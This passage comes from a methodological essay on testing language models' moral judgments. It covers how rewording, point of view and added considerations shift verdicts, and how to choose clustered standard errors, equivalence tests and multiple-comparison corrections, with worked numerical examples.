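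Elkins and Chun's fragility index is the largest of the four rates minus the smallest, so sampling noise alone pushes it above zero. The index averaged 0.52 over all models and dilemmas, and they interpret it as inconsistency under logically equivalent wording.

But the forms differ in meaning. The third form, with "even if it means robbing the store," implies that robbery is the only way to save the daughter. The first form doesn't, so someone who thinks the family should look for a loan or a charity can reject the first and accept the third. The fourth form begins with the proposal that a parent should not save a child, which many people would reject before thinking about the store. It also produced the highest rate in every group of models.

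Even the first two forms aren't exact opposites. As with the forum's questions about being in the wrong, a respondent who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently disagree with both. This scoring counts that respondent as opposing the action under the first form and endorsing it under the second, so the index would be 1, its maximum, even though the respondent's view is coherent.

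Small open models are unlikely to hold this tolerant view across so many dilemmas. They disagreed with "should" 71 per cent of the time and with "should not" 80 per cent of the time. Elkins and Chun suggest that the models respond to the action and fail to process the word "not". A general preference for answering "disagree", like the bias towards "no" that Huang measured, would produce almost the same figures. An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by offering "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" as answers, and by replacing "should not rob" with "should refrain from robbing". If the contradiction disappeared only with the second change, the word "not" would be the likely cause.

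Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their forms may have different implications, since "should not" implies that someone was considering the action. This problem is more serious than they allow. For the Chinese models, the plain "should" and "should not" forms differ by only 4 points on average, so much of the apparent fragility depends on the two conditional forms.

### What counts as irrelevant

On a strict view, a rewording that preserves the facts must preserve the verdict. The opposing view is that the way someone tells a story is itself evidence. A judge should allow for bias when hearing one party's account of a quarrel, and should allow for less when a neutral observer gives the same account.

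Persuasion cues are the clearest examples of edits that carry information. "They've done this kind of thing before" is a new fact about the other party. Friends' disapproval is also evidence, though weaker, because the friends may have heard only one side. In one story, the narrator had nudged an anxious girlfriend to avoid caffeine. When an edit replaced the closing question with a statement that the narrator had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. The events were the same, but a person who shows no doubt about having upset someone may deserve more blame than one who asks. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such cues may reasonably change verdicts, and that even their point-of-view edits can change how intentional an act seems.

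It is harder to judge whether a pronoun change is a fair control. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) wrote 27 versions each of 550 claims about what someone deserves, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." They asked nine models whether each claim was fair. The models called claims fair more often in the third person and less often in the second. They also favoured non-binary subjects and disfavoured men.

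Changing "I deserve" to "she deserves" could give a model information relevant to its verdict, since people tend to overrate their own merits. Gender is irrelevant when the stated reason is hard work. But Fernandes and colleagues marked gender with phrases such as "as a man", and a person who claims to deserve a raise "as a man" seems to be offering gender as part of the reason. The fair comparison is between "as a man", "as a woman" and "as a non-binary person", because all three share the odd phrasing. Comparing any of them with the unmarked sentence would mix the effect of gender with the effect of mentioning it.

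The comparison group for hardship should contain only edits that both sides would call irrelevant, such as changes to a shopfront's colour or the time of day. Point of view, social proof and remorse need separate results. If the comparison group includes them, a model that reasonably responds to remorse will seem noisy, and this apparent noise will hide its response to hardship.

### Who checks the meaning?

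The size of an edit is a poor guide to its moral relevance, which researchers can misjudge in either direction. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* changed one letter in an item about cutting off an elder's beard, so that the purpose was to "shave" rather than "shame" him. The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The researchers designed another edit to change the meaning, but it had little effect on human ratings. People rated driving an hour out of one's way to collect a friend 3.14, and driving a second out of one's way 3.01.

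Automatic checks are unlikely to catch such changes. Sauter and Schirmer used a program that scores similarity of meaning to compare their neutral base scenarios with the originals. Matching pairs averaged 0.90 and random pairs 0.27, so the scenarios kept their subject, but "shame" and "shave" would probably pass the same test.

Human reviewers do better, depending on what they have to judge. Two people checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited stories, and both found that every story preserved the core conflict. They disagreed much more about unintended changes. One reviewer reported them in 19 stories and the other in 8. The published agreement rate of 75 per cent implies that their lists shared only one story, so at least one reviewer saw an unintended change in 26 of the 100. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, such as shifts in tone, but a wording control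 has to hold tone constant.

A more direct check is to give each version to a different group of people and compare their verdicts. This takes a large sample, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equivalent. If opinion on the case is evenly split, ruling out a human shift of more than 5 points takes about 770 people per version. Pooling many edits of the same kind would reduce the number of people needed per edit, but it would miss the occasional edit that does shift people's verdicts.

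The risk of unintended changes is greater when a language model writes the edits. Gemini was instructed to write the third-person stories in "clear and neutral language", so it could remove anger and slang along with the first person. In one story, "my ex" became "their partner". When adding persuasion cues, Gemini was instructed to remove any statement that contradicted the cue, and one edit deleted the narrator's regret at losing their temper. Fernandes and colleagues found errors when they used Llama 3.3 to convert pronouns, and corrected the sentences by hand. Libert and colleagues report no human check that their paraphrases kept the meaning, which leaves some doubt about how much of the 99-point gap is due to wording alone.

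A sham edit can reduce this problem. The investigator asks the same model to rewrite the original story without changing its point of view, and uses the result as the baseline. Both versions then have the rewriter's style, and any effect that rewriting has on every text cancels when the investigator subtracts the baseline. The investigator should also fix the set of edits before seeing any verdicts, to avoid keeping only those that give a convenient result.

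### A test of relevant changes

Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, described at the start, adds considerations that are meant to matter morally. They controlled the form of the question well, using three templates and both orders of the actions, as Scherrer and colleagues had done, and they never changed the wording of the actions. GPT-4o wrote the variations and the researchers reviewed them. But they included no morally irrelevant edits, which they list as a limitation.

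Added length might itself shift verdicts. The base descriptions average 36 words, those with an added benefit 46, and those with an added description of suffering 49. The versions that make the beneficiary someone close to the reader average only 38, because they mostly replace one phrase with another, such as "a group of hostages" with "your family". These versions also shifted verdicts, so length can't be the whole explanation. However, they introduce the word "your", which may have its own effect. A version in which the hostages are "your bank's staff" would keep the word but remove most of the closeness.

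Averaging over many dilemmas also helps. If the added clauses had only random effects, pushing some verdicts up and others down, the average shift would be close to zero. Sauter and Schirmer found significant shifts for 21 of 24 combinations of moral rule and consideration. But averaging can't remove an effect that always goes in the same direction. All three kinds of variation were meant to make breaking the rule more attractive, so if longer or more vivid cases generally led models to favour action, that would look like sensitivity to reasons.

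Adding the opposite consideration would test this. In the hostage dilemma, one version could say that killing the gang's leader might prevent further deaths, and another of the same length could say that it might cause them. Suppose the first raises the rate of rule-breaking by 12 points and the second lowers it by 4. If the two reasons are about equally strong and neither rate is near 0 or 100 per cent, half the difference between the shifts, 8 points, is the effect of the reason, and their average, 4 points, is what any clause of that kind would add. This design needs only one extra version per dilemma, and researchers don't have to decide which facts are irrelevant.

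### What would settle the dispute

Experiments can partly settle whether point of view and social proof carry information for a model. For point of view, an investigator could take several hundred conflicts, write first-person and third-person versions with the same rewriter, and use the same question and labels for both. Half the runs would add that an independent witness has confirmed every detail. If the gap between verdicts on the two versions shrank once the facts were certain, it would reflect an adjustment for the narrator's bias, which is reasonable. If the gap stayed the same, the wording itself would be changing the verdict, and it would be right to count that as a fault, as the strict view does.

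For social proof, the investigator could vary how much the friends know while keeping the sentence the same length. The opinion of friends who watched the quarrel is better evidence than the opinion of friends who heard the narrator's summary, so a model that treats their opinion as evidence should shift further for the eyewitnesses. Equal shifts would suggest that the model responds to disapproval regardless of what the friends know. For gender, confirming the facts should make no difference, because gender is not evidence about who deserves a raise.

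People who agree about what happened still disagree about whether remorse should reduce blame. An experiment can show that a model blames an unrepentant narrator more when the events are certain, but it can't settle that disagreement. An investigator who uses remorse as a wording control assumes that remorse should not affect blame.

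## How many independent observations does an experiment contain?

Rewording a prompt in ways that should make no difference often changes the verdict, so all runs of one wording share the effect of that wording. Runs that share an effect like this form a *cluster*. A thousand runs of one prompt measure the verdict rate for that prompt very precisely, but they are weak evidence about the same case worded differently, and weaker still about other cases.

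Himmelreich's first 1,000 trolley runs give a 95 per cent interval of about 27 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o's rate of "yes". More runs that day would have narrowed the interval without revealing the much lower rate nine days later or the much higher one under other wordings. Himmelreich lists as a limitation that standard tests assume independent runs, while runs of a single model are not independent. This is too cautious for a claim about one prompt on one day, because separate requests are close to independent draws at that prompt's rate, but the lack of independence is a serious problem for any wider claim.

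### Matching the unit to the claim

Suppose an investigator writes 20 cases about overcharged clients, words each one 5 ways and runs each wording 10 times. This gives 1,000 runs, but the number of independent observations depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim | Unit | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually answers "tell" to this prompt | Run | 10 |
| The model usually answers "tell" in this case, whatever the wording | Wording | 5 |
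| The model usually answers "tell" in cases of this kind | Case | 20 |

For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation. Didenko and colleagues therefore treat models as clusters when they rank them. Even this may overstate the number of independent observations, since models from one company share much of their training.

### Wordings or runs?

Let *K* be the number of wordings of one case, *n* the number of runs of each, *p* the average verdict rate, and σ the standard deviation of the verdict rate between wordings. The variance of the measured average is approximately

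σ²/*K* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*Kn*).

The first term comes from the choice of wordings and the second from the randomness of the runs. Running the same wordings more times reduces only the second term. The table uses σ = 15 percentage points and *p* = 50 per cent.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Naive standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
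| 5 | 20 | 100 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

The naive standard error is calculated as if every run were independent. With 10,000 runs of one wording, it is thirty times too small for a claim about the case however it is worded.

To measure this loss in language models, Didenko and colleagues use a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The formula gives the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Here ρ is 0.15²/0.25 = 0.09. For 100 runs of one wording, the design effect is 9.9, so the runs are equivalent to about 10 independent observations. Ten runs of each of ten wordings have a design effect of 1.81 and are equivalent to about 55. An investigator who tests only one wording can't calculate the loss, because estimating σ requires more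 than one.

### Using the same wordings with and without the consideration

Most of these experiments are after a shift rather than a rate, and subtraction removes some of the variance between wordings. If one wording makes the model 20 points more likely to answer "tell" both with and without the hardship sentence, those 20 points cancel. This works only if the investigator uses the same wordings for both versions and calculates a separate shift for each wording. The variance of the average shift is then

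τ²/*K* + [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)]/(*Kn*),

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the average rates without and with the consideration, and τ is the standard deviation of the *shift* between wordings. With different wordings for the two versions, the sum of the two variances between wordings would replace τ².

Here are two invented results for the billing case, with so many runs that their randomness hardly matters.

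| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hardship | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| With hardship, steady shifts | 57% | 63% | 76% | 84% | 95% | 75% |
| With hardship, uneven shifts | 80% | 45% | 95% | 60% | 95% | 75% |

In the steady result, the shifts run from 13 to 17 points and the standard error of their average is 0.7 points. An investigator who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 9.9 points. In the uneven result, the shifts run from −10 to +40 points, and even the paired standard error is 10.1 points, because pairing can't remove variation in the effect of hardship itself. The average shift is 15 points in both results, but only the steady one supports a claim about new wordings.

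### Clustered and paired standard errors

Current practice in testing language models owes much to Miller, of Anthropic, who in 2024 brought together methods that social scientists had long used. Miller treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger imaginary population of questions, and warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were separate questions. The formulas compare two models on the same questions, but they work equally well for one model with and without a consideration. If *dᵢ꜀* is the shift for wording *i* of case *c*, *d̄* the average shift, and *N* the total number of wordings over all cases, the standard error is

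(1/*N*) × √[Σ꜀ (Σᵢ (*dᵢ꜀* − *d̄*))²].

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a case before squaring them. If the shifts for all five wordings of a case deviate in the same direction, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. If the shifts vary independently, the deviations tend to cancel. When every case has the same number of wordings, averaging the shifts within each case and treating each average as one observation gives almost the same standard error.

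Miller found that clustering made a large difference on some tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the naive one. MGSM is the closer parallel to a moral case presented in several wordings. On RACE-H the ratio was only 1.10, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

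The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula halves the variance of the difference. (The paper's worked example gives a reduction of a third, apparently by mistake.)

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose verdict rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across cases, and the answers are single words. The variance between cases is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of a case is 1/6. At temperature 0 every rate becomes 0 or 100 per cent, so the variance between runs disappears but the variance between cases triples to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 repeating runs no longer reduces it.

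Later work has mostly extended this approach. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a cluster of model outputs as one prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to any of them. In one of its datasets, 195 prompt identifiers reduce to 75 clusters, and in another, 670 identifiers reduce to 52 clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects Miller's formulas to mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between clusters as part of a regression. A simple mixed model assumes that the correlation is the same within every cluster, whereas Miller's formula uses the correlations observed in the data.

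For an experiment on moral considerations, the mixed model needs to let the shift vary by case. A model with a separate starting rate for each case but a single shift for all of them treats the uneven result above as if it were steady. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses only separate starting rates in its minimal example, but recommends adding separate shifts, called random slopes, where the condition varies within items.

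Chandrahas implements the standard methods in the software library evalci, which reads a table with one row per item, model and repeated answer. One function resamples whole clusters instead of single answers, so all runs of a case stay together. Another runs paired tests on the differences between two sets of scores. To test a consideration, an investigator can average over the runs, then enter the two versions of each case in the places meant for two models. The library groups rows only by the labels the investigator supplies, so two paraphrases entered as separate items will count as separate.

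### New cases or more runs?

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the two sources of variance by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. Even unlimited runs could therefore narrow the confidence interval for a typical model's score by only 14 per cent. They recommend running each problem two or three times, which is enough to estimate the variances, and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

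That advice doesn't apply directly to shifts. Most of the variance in a programming score comes from some problems being harder than others, but similar differences between moral cases cancel in a paired comparison. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across cases, and the verdict rates are near 50 per cent. With *C* cases and *n* runs per version, the variance of the average shift is (0.01 + 0.5/*n*)/*C*. Going from one run to 50 cuts it from 0.51/*C* to 0.02/*C*, a far larger reduction than in the programming data. Unlimited runs would only halve that, to 0.01/*C*.

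Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of runs when new problems cost money. Applied to this example, it is

*n* = √(0.5/0.01 × cost of a new case/cost of one run of each version).

If writing and checking a case costs as much as 100 pairs of runs, the best number of pairs per case is about 71. Sauter and Schirmer's 60 runs per version look sensible by this standard, but running a single case 1,000 times would be a poor use of money if the goal is to support a general claim.

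### Too few clusters

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are too small for this approximation. In their simulations, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. Clustered and paired versions of the intervals also failed in small samples. The failure is clearest when all the verdicts agree. If the billing model answers "tell" in 20 runs out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84 to 100 per cent.

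For clustered data, only Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method achieved the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the main simulations drew the true values from the same distributions that it assumed. When they tried other distributions, it generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the central limit theorem. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data, but *A validity-guided workflow* recommends a standard one, clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction.

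A claim about cases depends on the number of cases, however many runs there are. Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, and report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5 per cent false-positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent.

Huang is a good example of how to choose the independent unit. The study made 1.35 million requests, nearly 3,000 for each dilemma in each configuration, but it counts at most 18 clusters per comparison, one for each dilemma in its main set. The requests give "stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom", because they make the figure for each dilemma more precise without adding dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Luna's verdict attachment of 0.42 therefore has an interval from 0.27 to 0.58, which would be far narrower if every request counted as independent. Even this interval may be slightly too narrow, since 18 clusters is well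 below 50. It also treats the question forms as fixed, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from writing new ones.

An experiment with only five cases can't produce a significant result at the 0.05 level in a two-sided sign-flip test, however many times each case is run. The test, which evalci includes, assumes that if a consideration has no effect, each case's measured shift is as likely to be positive as negative. It compares the observed average shift with the averages under every possible combination of signs. If all five cases shift upwards, the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. If there are six cases and all shift upwards, it is 2/64, or about 0.03.

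### Are the cases a sample or the target?

Psychologists were arguing about this question long before language models. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised studies of language that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general, an error he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016) credits Clark with showing that if the analysis ignores differences between the words, the chance of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of people grows.

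Runs of a language model can serve the same role as Clark's subjects, and they are much cheaper to add. Suppose hardship shifts verdicts up in some cases and down in others, and the shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. An investigator picks five cases at random, with rates near 50 per cent, and tests the average shift using only the variation between runs.

| Runs per version of each case | Chance of a significant average shift |
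|---|---|
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 89% |

Each significant result correctly describes the five cases but is false as a claim about cases of this kind, because the average shift across all such cases is zero. This is manufactured sensitivity, and it gets worse as the investigator collects more data.

In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) found the same fault widespread in their field and proposed mixed models that treat both people and stimuli as samples. Using the same stimuli in both conditions does not fix the problem, as Chang and Lane show with two invented datasets of ratings for cake and ice cream in the same three flavours. Each person's average ratings are identical in the two datasets, so an analysis that ignores flavour gives a p-value of 0.001 for both. A mixed model gives 0.019 when ice cream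 is rated higher by a similar margin in every flavour, and 0.18 when the preference depends on the flavour.

Tests that treat stimuli as a sample can also be too conservative. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated the tests then in use and found that those encouraged by Clark's critique were very conservative when the stimuli hardly differed, so they would miss real effects. However, ignoring one source of variation could raise the false-positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases.

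A more basic reply is that a fixed set of cases can be the target. A firm that wants to know how a model handles the twelve situations in its ethics manual has no larger population in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the listed questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

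Pooling all the runs gives the wrong interval, whether the target is new problems or the fixed set that was tested. In the programming data of Zhou and colleagues, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems tested. It was too wide for those 99 because pooling treats lasting differences between problems as randomness between runs.

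The same choice arises for wordings. Under the stance view, they are a sample of the ways to ask about a case, so σ belongs in the standard error. Under the protocol view, a company may care only about the prompt in its product, and then only the runs vary. Either view is defensible if the conclusion is limited to what the experiment is meant to measure. The claim "This model responds to hardship" extends beyond any fixed list of cases, so its error estimate needs to include variation between cases.

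Such a figure still depends on the assumption that the cases resemble a random sample from some larger population. Zhou and colleagues admit that this is an idealisation for their problems, which were simply the most recent ones. The assumption is at least as idealised when researchers choose moral dilemmas because they are famous or difficult, and no formula can correct for leaving out ordinary ones.

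### When no shift appears

Finding no significant shift is often not enough to conclude that the model ignores the consideration. Suppose the hardship sentence moves the rate of "tell" by 2 points, with a standard error of 6.5. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −11 to 15, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a large one. Zhou and colleagues note that with 99 problems they would usually miss a difference between prompts of less than about 5 points, so they rightly do not claim that the prompts made no difference.

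An *equivalence test* can support a claim of insensitivity. Before collecting data, the investigator sets a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, say 5 points. The investigator then tests whether the data rule out a shift of +5 or more and a shift of −5 or less, each at the 5 per cent level. Both are ruled out if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

| Measured shift (points) | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? | Conclusion |
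|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | −8.7 to 12.7 | No | No | Undecided |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | No | Yes | Any shift is too small to matter |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes | A real shift, but too small to matter |
| 12 | 4.0 | 5.4 to 18.6 | Yes | No | A shift large enough to matter |

If the true shift is zero and the verdict rate is near 50 per cent, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,700 runs per version of a single prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. A claim about cases of this kind needs about 70 cases, with 50 runs per version of each, to have the same chance if the shift has a standard deviation of 10 points across cases. With 18 cases, the chance of passing would be only about 30 per cent even with unlimited runs.

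Investigators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because someone who has seen an interval from −6 to 4 can always decide that 7 points is too small to matter. The choice is partly a moral judgment. Choosing a margin of 5 points means accepting that up to one manager in 20 might get different advice because of the client's hardship. That margin would be far too lax for a decision about emergency care.

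Saturation can make the test too easy to pass, because a rate of 99 per cent can rise by at most one point, which falls within the margin. A claim about the model's stance needs a margin in log-odds or ratings, or cases that start near the middle of the scale. Opposite shifts can also cancel out in the average. If hardship adds 20 points in half the cases and subtracts 20 in the other half, the average shift is zero and a large enough experiment will pass the test, although the model responds strongly in every case. The investigator should therefore report the average shift together with the spread of shifts across cases, after subtracting from that spread the part expected from randomness between runs.

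## How should many comparisons be handled?

Once a study reports how shifts vary across cases, readers will want to know which cases shifted, and that requires a separate test for each one. An investigator with ten models, 20 cases and five considerations has 1,000 shifts to test. Suppose 50 of them are real and each test has 80 per cent power. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the investigator will find about 40 of the real shifts and about 47 false ones, because 5 per cent of the other 950 tests will be significant by chance. More than half of the significant results are then false, even though each test works as intended.

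Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some lower the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. Others estimate all the shifts together in one model, which pulls the noisy estimates towards the average. Still others name their comparisons in advance and leave them unadjusted.

### Three corrections on six p-values

Suppose the investigator adds six considerations to the billing case, one at a time, and gets the p-values in the table. Five of them are below 0.05.

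The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with six tests a p-value must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, to count as significant. Holm's method compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* p-values with *i* × 0.05/*m*. The largest p-value within its limit and all smaller ones count as significant.

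| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | All three |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | None |
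| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

The third p-value misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit but still counts, because the fourth is within its limit.

Bonferroni and Holm control the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false finding among all the tests. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. The difference is large for the 1,000 shifts, assuming the tests are independent.

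| Method | Real shifts found, out of 50 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 | 47 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 14 | Fewer than 1 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | Almost none |

With a Bonferroni correction, this design misses nine in ten real shifts. Restoring 80 per cent power would take about three times as many runs, which is often affordable with a language model but seldom with human subjects.

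Tests of moral considerations are rarely independent. The investigator compares all six considerations with the same runs of the original case, so if those runs by chance contain too few "tell" verdicts, all six shifts will look too large. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence, but they waste power. If the six tests were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test, yet the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0083 instead of 0.05.

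The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.45 for six tests and about 7.5 for 1,000. Under this version, only the first p-value in the list above would pass. Dependence also makes false findings cluster, so an average of 5 per cent can mean that many experiments have none and a few have many.

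The choice of correction method can change which differences count as significant. Chandrahas took the published scores of nine models on a knowledge test with 14,042 questions and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, all with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Using a normal approximation, their unadjusted p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so each gap would have been significant if tested alone. All 36 comparisons would also have been significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, because it counts every result as significant when the largest unadjusted p-value is no more than 0.05.

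### Which tests belong in the family?

A *family* is the set of tests that share a correction, and an investigator can weaken any correction by defining the family narrowly. Splitting the 1,000 tests into 200 families of five, one for each combination of model and case, raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.00005 to 0.01. About nine or ten false findings would then count as significant.

A sensible family contains every test that could have supported the claim. If an investigator tests ten models and claims that hardship shifts verdicts in at least one, the family has ten tests, even if the paper discusses only one of them. Elkins and Chun use different families for different claims. They apply Bonferroni to three comparisons between groups of models, and Benjamini–Hochberg to the much longer list of tests for each model and dilemma.

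Critics of corrections for multiple comparisons find it odd that also testing the effect of a promise should weaken the evidence for a hardship effect. Defenders reply that the evidence in the hardship runs is the same, but someone who reports only the best of many results needs to meet a higher standard. This reply is persuasive when the investigator searched for something to report, but much less so when the paper gives every result and the reader cares about one of them.

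### Estimating everything together

Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that the usual corrections address the wrong problem. They point out that few effects are exactly zero, and that getting an effect's sign wrong or exaggerating its size is a worse mistake. They recommend a *hierarchical model*, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data.

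Suppose the true shifts for different considerations average μ with a standard deviation of τ, and one measured shift *y* has standard error *s*. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the model's estimate is

μ + [τ²/(τ² + *s*²)] × (*y* − μ).

With μ = 5 points, τ = 5 and the billing experiment's *s* of 6.5, the measured shift of 15 becomes 8.7, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 16. With 400 runs per version instead of 100, *s* would fall to 3.3 and the estimate would be 12. The model therefore shrinks a surprising result more when it is noisier. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimate at 15 and only widens the interval around it.

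The method's weakness is that it assumes a shape for the common distribution. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, 950 of the true shifts are zero and the other 50 are each 2.8 standard errors in size. A model that fits one bell curve to all of them would shrink a correctly measured real shift from 2.8 standard errors to about 0.9, and the investigator would miss it. A distribution that allows for many zeros and a few large effects would do better, but the investigator has to think of using one. With only six considerations, the estimate of τ would also be very imprecise.

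The hierarchical model is still the best of the three approaches for estimating how strongly a language model responds to each of many similar considerations. But it is a poor way to look for a few rare exceptions, as safety tests often must.

### Contrasts named in advance

Huang reports ordinary 95 per cent intervals for comparisons specified beforehand, without adjusting for multiple comparisons in the main results. Huang defends this by arguing that the important biases, such as −0.70 and +0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, are not "borderline cells a multiplicity discount would erase". That is right, since the +0.42 would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for every bias in the paper's main figure.

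But there can still be many comparisons even when they are named in advance. That figure gives eleven distinct bias components for each of 23 configurations, or 253 in all. Even if no biases existed, about 13 of the unadjusted intervals would exclude zero, and if the components were independent, about 43 per cent of configurations would have at least one such interval. The claim that every configuration shows some bias is therefore much weaker than the claims about the largest biases. The number of configurations showing bias fell from 23 to 20 when Huang corrected for multiple comparisons and set aside very small effects.

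Leaving a comparison unadjusted is easiest to justify when a study has one main contrast, such as the average effect of hardship over all cases in one model. The investigator can then label every other comparison exploratory.

### Selection without a test

Choosing the largest of several results exaggerates it, even when nobody computes a p-value. Elkins and Chun's fragility index, the largest of four rates minus the smallest, has this problem. Suppose a model's true rate is 50 per cent under all four forms of the question. With 30 runs of each form, a measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.25/30) = 0.091. The largest of four such rates exceeds the smallest by 2.06 standard deviations on average, so the index averages about 0.19 even though its true value is zero.

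Elkins and Chun call a model robust on a dilemma if the index is below 0.2. A perfectly steady model with a true rate of 50 per cent would miss that label in nearly half of experiments. At a true rate of 90 per cent, the expected index falls to about 0.11, so models score higher for being undecided as well as for being inconsistent. Using ten forms instead of four would raise the average index of the steady 50 per cent model to about 0.28.

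This bias matters mainly near the lower limit. Elkins and Chun found an index above 0.5 for 45 per cent of their combinations of model and dilemma, and chance can't plausibly produce an index that high. They also tested each combination for differences between the forms, and 61.9 per cent were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. But 87 per cent had an index of 0.2 or more, so at least a quarter of all combinations were labelled moderately or highly fragile without a significant difference between the forms.

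Libert and colleagues found a 99-point spread between paraphrases. This was the largest of 135 spreads (nine models, three scenarios and five levels of stakes), but it is still too large to be explained by chance. If every true rate had been a steady 50 per cent, the largest spread would typically have been about 25 points. Even Mistral Large, the model with the smallest maximum, reached 46. The paper's stability score, described earlier, avoids the bias that comes from picking the largest spread.

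Another remedy is to use half of the runs to find which wordings give the highest and lowest rates, then measure the gap between those two wordings in the other half. If the wordings don't really differ, this gap averages zero.

The same caution applies to headline figures. Huang's estimate of +0.42 for GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to give the answer that means yes is the largest of 15, which cover different answer labels and amounts of reasoning. The estimates range from 0.16 to 0.42, and all 15 intervals exclude zero, so selection didn't create the tendency, but 0.42 overstates its typical size. Huang ran another experiment and found that the tendency shrinks when the question is reversed in another way, which no correction for multiple comparisons would have revealed.

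### Exaggerated shifts and wrong signs

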